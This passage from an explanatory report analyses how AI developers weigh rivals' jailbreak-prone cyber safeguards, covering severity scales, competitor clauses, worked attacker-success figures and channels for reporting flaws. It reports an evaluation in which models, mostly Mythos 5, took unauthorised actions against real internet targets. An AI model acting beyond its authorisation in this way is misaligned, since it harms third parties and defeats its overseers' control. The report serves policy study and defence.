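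If the first score is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The rating of Amazon's finding would therefore depend almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison with other models. If other available tools offer everything the bypass unlocked, it is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. If they don't, the other scores count, and some could be high, because the technique took little skill, judging by Moussouris's description, and the press had outlined it within days. The officials and Anthropic disagreed about the first score, so they could use the same scale and still reach very different ratings.

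The rating can also change over time, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious at the time. The same jailbreak would score zero for added capability today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A developer that quotes an old rating of a rival's jailbreak should therefore check whether other tools can now do the same thing.

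The bug-bounty programme 0DIN measures severity differently. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with up to 4 points for the share of developers and models that a technique affects and the rest for how well it works across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A technique that worked on every developer's models would therefore gain points from 0DIN, but its help would count for less on Anthropic's scale if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. 0DIN's method is better for spotting weaknesses that the whole industry should fix, while Anthropic's is closer to measuring how much an attacker would gain from Fable 5 in particular, which is what the government needed to know in June.

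A scale would not have prevented the June dispute unless someone was responsible for applying it. CNAS argued in late June that the government needs one place to receive jailbreak reports and a set process for judging their severity and choosing a response. It also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with AI companies to track whether attacks or defences are improving faster.

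## What to do with the verdict

A developer that has judged a rival's defences against cyber misuse can keep its own safeguards as they are, raise them to match the rival's stronger ones, lower them because the rival's are weaker, or report any weakness it found so that someone can fix it. It can also combine these, for example by reporting a weakness and keeping its own safeguards as they are.

Keeping safeguards at the same level makes sense when the evidence about the rival is weak, but strict safeguards can cause false alarms. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic was working in June 2026 to reduce false alarms on Fable 5 but was not going to abandon its strict approach. Williams and colleagues point out that strictness can also benefit a company, because a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff,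 and strong protections may already meet the rules that governments introduce later.

Improving safeguards does the most good at the companies where they are weakest. A developer that already stops 95 per cent of attackers can stop at most another 5 per cent, and some of those will then try a weaker model. There is far more to gain at a developer that stops only half, and a better rival's results show that improvement is possible. But if the weaker developer copies its rival's strict filter without also setting up trusted access for security professionals, it may mostly block defenders.

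### The argument for lowering

Anthropic's old competitor clause and OpenAI's current one rest on similar reasoning. If attackers can get equivalent help from a poorly protected model, strict safeguards elsewhere burden honest customers and prevent few attacks. OpenAI wrote that a careless rival could limit how much OpenAI's safeguards reduce risk. Neither company mentions commercial pressure in its framework, but Williams and colleagues suspect it is part of the reason for these clauses, since safeguards take time and money.

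The reasoning deserves to be taken seriously in cyber, where a looser filter would help many defenders. But Williams and colleagues argue that the total risk of misuse stays the same only under certain conditions. They name three, and don't claim that the list is complete:

- Attackers know that the weaker model exists and can help them.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

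They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Professional cybercriminals probably know about the alternatives, as the users who asked ChatGPT about DeepSeek did. Less experienced attackers may use the product they have heard of, even if an obscure one would help them more. If the developer of the famous product lowers its safeguards, these attackers get help they wouldn't have found elsewhere.

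Switching models is easy for someone who types questions into a chat window, but harder for a group that has built software around one model, as the espionage group that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had done with Claude. Such a group would have to adapt its software and check that the new model could do the work.

The third condition fails if the models have different strengths. An attacker might use one model to find a flaw and another to write the exploit, completing an attack that neither model would have supported from start to finish. Even two identical models could help an attacker more than one would if their safeguards failed on different requests, because the attacker could take any request that one model refused to the other.

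### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 attackers want a model's help. Of these, 600 use a rival's model, whose safeguards stop half of them, and 400 use yours, whose safeguards stop 95 per cent. The rival's model helps 300 and yours helps 20, so 320 attackers get help. If you lower your safeguards to the rival's level, yours helps 200 and the total rises to 500. If all 1,000 would use the rival's model anyway, 500 get help whatever safeguards you use.

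The table adds two cases in which every attacker tries both models.

| What attackers do | Successes if you stop 95% | Successes if you stop 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 use the rival's model, 400 use yours, and nobody switches | 320 | 500 | 180 |
| All 1,000 use only the rival's model | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| All 1,000 try both, and the two sets of safeguards fail independently | 525 | 750 | 225 |
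| All 1,000 try both, and anyone the rival stops would also fail against yours | 500 | 500 | 0 |

Lowering your safeguards can therefore do harm even when attackers can easily switch models. In the third case, attackers move freely between the models, yet lowering your safeguards does the most damage, because half of the attackers the rival stops can then get past yours. In the fourth, the same people fail against both models, perhaps because they lack the skill to find a jailbreak. Real attackers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. A developer can estimate roughly where by running the same attacks on both models and checking how often one model stops an attack that the other lets through.

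OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent only part of the increase. In the first case, if you lowered your safeguards to stop 60 per cent of attackers, they would still be better than the rival's, but 460 attackers would succeed instead of 320. OpenAI could make such a change only if it also met its other condition, that total risk must not rise "meaningfully", and it would be hard to argue that 140 more successes in every 1,000 attempts is not a meaningful rise.

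A mistaken verdict makes matters worse. If the rival stops 90 per cent of its 600 attackers but you believe it stops only half, 80 attackers succeed in total before you act. If you then weaken your own safeguards to match, so that they stop only half of your attackers, the total rises to 260, more than three times as many.

The example assumes that all attackers are equally dangerous and that both models are equally capable. A developer would have to give more weight to an attacker who could shut down a hospital than to one who wants to deface a website. It would also need to know whether its own model was more capable than the rival's, because two models can both count as High under OpenAI's framework and still differ considerably in how much they can help an expert.

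A narrower change is easier to justify. The developer could loosen its filter only for the kinds of request that the rival's model, with its ordinary safeguards on, answers about as well as the developer's own model. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it decides which vulnerability searches to block on Fable 5. The developer would have to test each kind of request separately, but it wouldn't have to prove that the rival's defences are inadequate overall.

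### How standards could erode

Williams and colleagues describe how comparisons with competitors could weaken safeguards across the industry, even if every company judged its rivals correctly. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons a safety norm and others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone.

The other dynamic, which they call the "boiling frog", is slower. Each company makes a change that adds only a little risk, and nobody keeps track of the total. If ten companies in turn each raised total risk by 3 per cent, it would rise by about 34 per cent overall. The baseline also moves, because each company compares its model with existing ones, including those that other companies have already loosened. Comparing every change with the level of risk on a fixed date would expose the drift, but that would require measuring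 risk across the whole industry, which no company is in a position to do.

Lowering safeguards could also expose a company to lawsuits. A developer that introduces a safeguard has acknowledged the risk it addresses. If the developer later weakens the safeguard because a competitor is careless, and someone is hurt, it will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's clause would add to this problem because the company has to announce the adjustment, which would leave a public record that it knew about the danger.

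The developer might reply that the attacker would have got the same help from the rival. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could claim that the worker would have developed cancer anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and it is uncertain how a court would treat a cyberattack carried out with two AI models. Still, a company's lawyers shouldn't assume that a small marginal risk keeps its liability low.

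### What the companies have done so far

No company appears to have publicly used a competitor clause to lower its cyber safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce such a change, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one. It also tightened its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that GPT-6 Astra was even harder to jailbreak. Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, apparently without having used it.

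A rival's weakness could still influence a company that doesn't use a clause, for instance through the ordinary release decisions of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders would see the resulting safeguards but not necessarily the reason for them. For example, The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model in 2026. That alone is not evidence that a competitor's conduct prompted the change, since a company may loosen a filter because it blocks too many honest users.

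Critics have focused on a related retreat, from promises to pause development. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

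The panel gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its February changes and that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The second recommendation matters for any decision to lower safeguards, because even a careful comparison by the group may not determine the outcome if executives can set it aside.

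The grades are a poor guide to cyber defences. Reviewers worked mainly from public documents and the companies' own survey answers, set their own weights for the indicators, and assessed policies as well as practice. A company could earn a good grade for its framework and still have a weak cyber classifier.

The companies published their defence of promises that depend on what competitors do before the index came out. Anthropic justified its February rewrite by arguing that one company's restraint can't keep total risk low, and added in April that it remained free to pause. OpenAI's defence relies on its promise to stay more protective than a careless rival.

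Anthropic's argument is a good reason to seek rules that bind everyone, but it doesn't answer the reviewers' complaint. Outsiders can't hold a company to a pause that it is free to make but hasn't promised. They also can't hold Anthropic to its public safety goals, which the company describes as "no hard commitments", as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar objection to recent statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in favour of being able to slow down. Those statements would apply only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Anthropic has since made at least one promise that doesn't depend on its rivals, its September commitment to host embedded evaluators.

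### Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi welcomes the report's separate treatment of how much risk the company's models pose in absolute terms and how much they add given that other developers' models exist. A company may add very little to a danger that is already unacceptable, so if it published only the added risk, readers might wrongly conclude that the situation is safe.

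Anthropic's risk report offers little help in judging a rival's cyber safeguards. A security blogger's detailed reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds no chapter on offensive cyber and no formal rating for it. The risk report rates only the four threats in Anthropic's policy, so it contains no formal estimate of how much Claude adds to the cyber risk that rivals' models already create.

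According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic states that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently protect its model weights from the most sophisticated state attackers. This comparison is about theft, and it does not show which company's classifiers are better at stopping an ordinary customer from misusing a model. Neither ai.rud.is nor Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) mentions any comparison of defences against cyber misuse.

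Cybersecurity nevertheless shaped much of the report. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it later attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute had run one challenge 122 times on several models in late July, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without authorisation. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and their normal safeguards were off, so this was not misuse by customers.

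One part of the report does concern misuse. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, to help it detect campaigns spread over many requests. It has also needed to examine many requests together to catch attackers who had taken over a customer's account. Some customers currently have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data, and ai.rud.is expects some in regulated industries to object to the change. A competitor can compare this safeguard unusually easily, since companies generally publish how long they keep data. A rival that deletes all data immediately can't review a month of requests, however good its classifiers are.

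Zvi finds it odd that the main threats omit cyber. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's own policy proposals support him. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended that developers answer to a government agency for four kinds of risk, including offensive cyber operations, because the potential harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

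The omission also affects who has to approve a decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk. That rule probably wouldn't apply if Anthropic used the argument for cyber risk only in a system card or an internal meeting. There is also no outside review for now. The trust can request one but, according to The Next Web, had not done so for the August report.

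### When the weaker model is open-weight

The case for a developer lowering its safeguards is strongest when the rival model with weaker safeguards is open-weight. If the model is closed, the rival may soon repair its safeguards, and the developer would then have to raise its own again. But a rival cannot repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and the safeguards on those copies probably stop almost nobody who is determined to misuse the model.

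The limit is then what the model can do, so much depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gap at less than a year. A writer at ai.rud.is thinks it has already closed in cyber, and complains that Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 while GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, is free to all. He gives this as an opinion, without test results. If he is right, restricting Mythos achieves much less than Anthropic hopes, but if the open model is even a few months behind, the restrictions still limit access to the abilities that matter most.

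Suppose that an open model can do everything that 900 of 1,000 attackers need, and that only your model can help the other 100. Your safeguards can do little to stop the 900 if those attackers know about the open model and can run it. Safeguards that stop 95 per cent of the other 100 let 5 succeed, while weaker ones that stop half let 50 succeed. Lowering safeguards for all work would therefore let 45 more attackers succeed, all at tasks that nobody could do with the open model. Lowering them only for work that the open model does equally well would avoid this.

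However, some of the 900 may not switch. Williams and colleagues think that moving from a closed model to an open one can be comparatively hard, because the user needs computing power and has to get the software working. A petty criminal might give up, but a state agency would not. The closed developer's investigators can no longer catch attackers who do switch. This is a drawback of refusing them, but a small one if the alternative is to help them.

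A developer that sells in the European Union also has to consider the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supports compliance with the AI Act. Williams and colleagues say the code appears to let companies use open models as a comparison when deciding how well to protect a model from theft. They find it less clear whether companies can do the same for risks from the model's use. A company therefore shouldn't relax its cyber classifiers on the basis of what the code allows for theft.

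### Where to report a weakness

Reporting can do more good than any change a developer makes to its own model. In the first case of the worked example, 320 attackers succeeded, and 300 of them used the rival's model. Perfecting the developer's own safeguards would stop at most the other 20. If a report led the rival to stop 95 per cent of attackers as well, the number who succeed would fall from 320 to 50.

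A company that hopes to relax its own safeguards has a reason not to tell a rival about a flaw in the rival's defences, because it loses its excuse once the rival fixes the flaw. OpenAI's clause does not require it to tell the rival before making an adjustment. Adding that requirement would be a small burden on OpenAI, and would give the rival a chance to correct a mistaken verdict or repair a real weakness before OpenAI lowered its safeguards.

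Telling the rival directly is usually the best first step. Its engineers can reproduce the problem, check their logs for people who have already exploited it, and fix it without attackers learning the method. The report should go through a channel that only the rival's security team can read, and should give the model's version and settings, the date, the number of attempts and the harmful answers obtained. However, the rival may dispute the finding or do nothing.

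The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to a flaw that affects several companies. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, and a shared warning lets all the companies test for it at once. The Forum's draft severity scale could also help them agree on how urgent the flaw is. But its reach is limited. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's July test, was not among the six members whose thresholds the Forum compared. As a trade body, the Forum also can't order a member to repair anything. Members would need to stick to technical warnings, since agreeing on how strict their products should be might raise competition law questions.

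A government can investigate a company that ignores warnings and, in some circumstances, restrict its product. It may also know about attackers or victims that the companies don't know about. Developers already pass on some information. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company shared what it learned from disrupted operations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. That information was about attackers, but a complaint about a competitor's safeguards is more delicate because the company making it may profit from it.

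A developer that finds a flaw in a rival's defences should report it first to a specialist body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, unless it has evidence that attackers are already using the flaw to cause serious harm. A specialist body can repeat the test and compare the result with what other models do before anyone decides on a penalty. The day after Amazon's chief executive raised the Fable 5 bypass with senior officials, the government restricted the model, while the severity of the flaw was still in dispute. The developer should also disclose its commercial interest in the outcome.

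Publishing the verdict puts pressure on a company that has failed to act and helps customers and defenders understand the risks they face. It also shows attackers which model is easier to misuse. If publicity in the worked example moved 200 of your 400 attackers to the rival before it had repaired anything, successes would rise from 320 to 410. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the rival time to respond and then publishing the results without the method, much as FAR.AI did with its leaderboard. A developer that publishes a rival's failure should also publish its own model's result on the same test, because readers will otherwise reasonably suspect an advertisement.

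With an open-weight model, a private report can improve only the next release. Warning the maintainers of software the model can attack may be more useful, so that they can repair it before the technique spreads.
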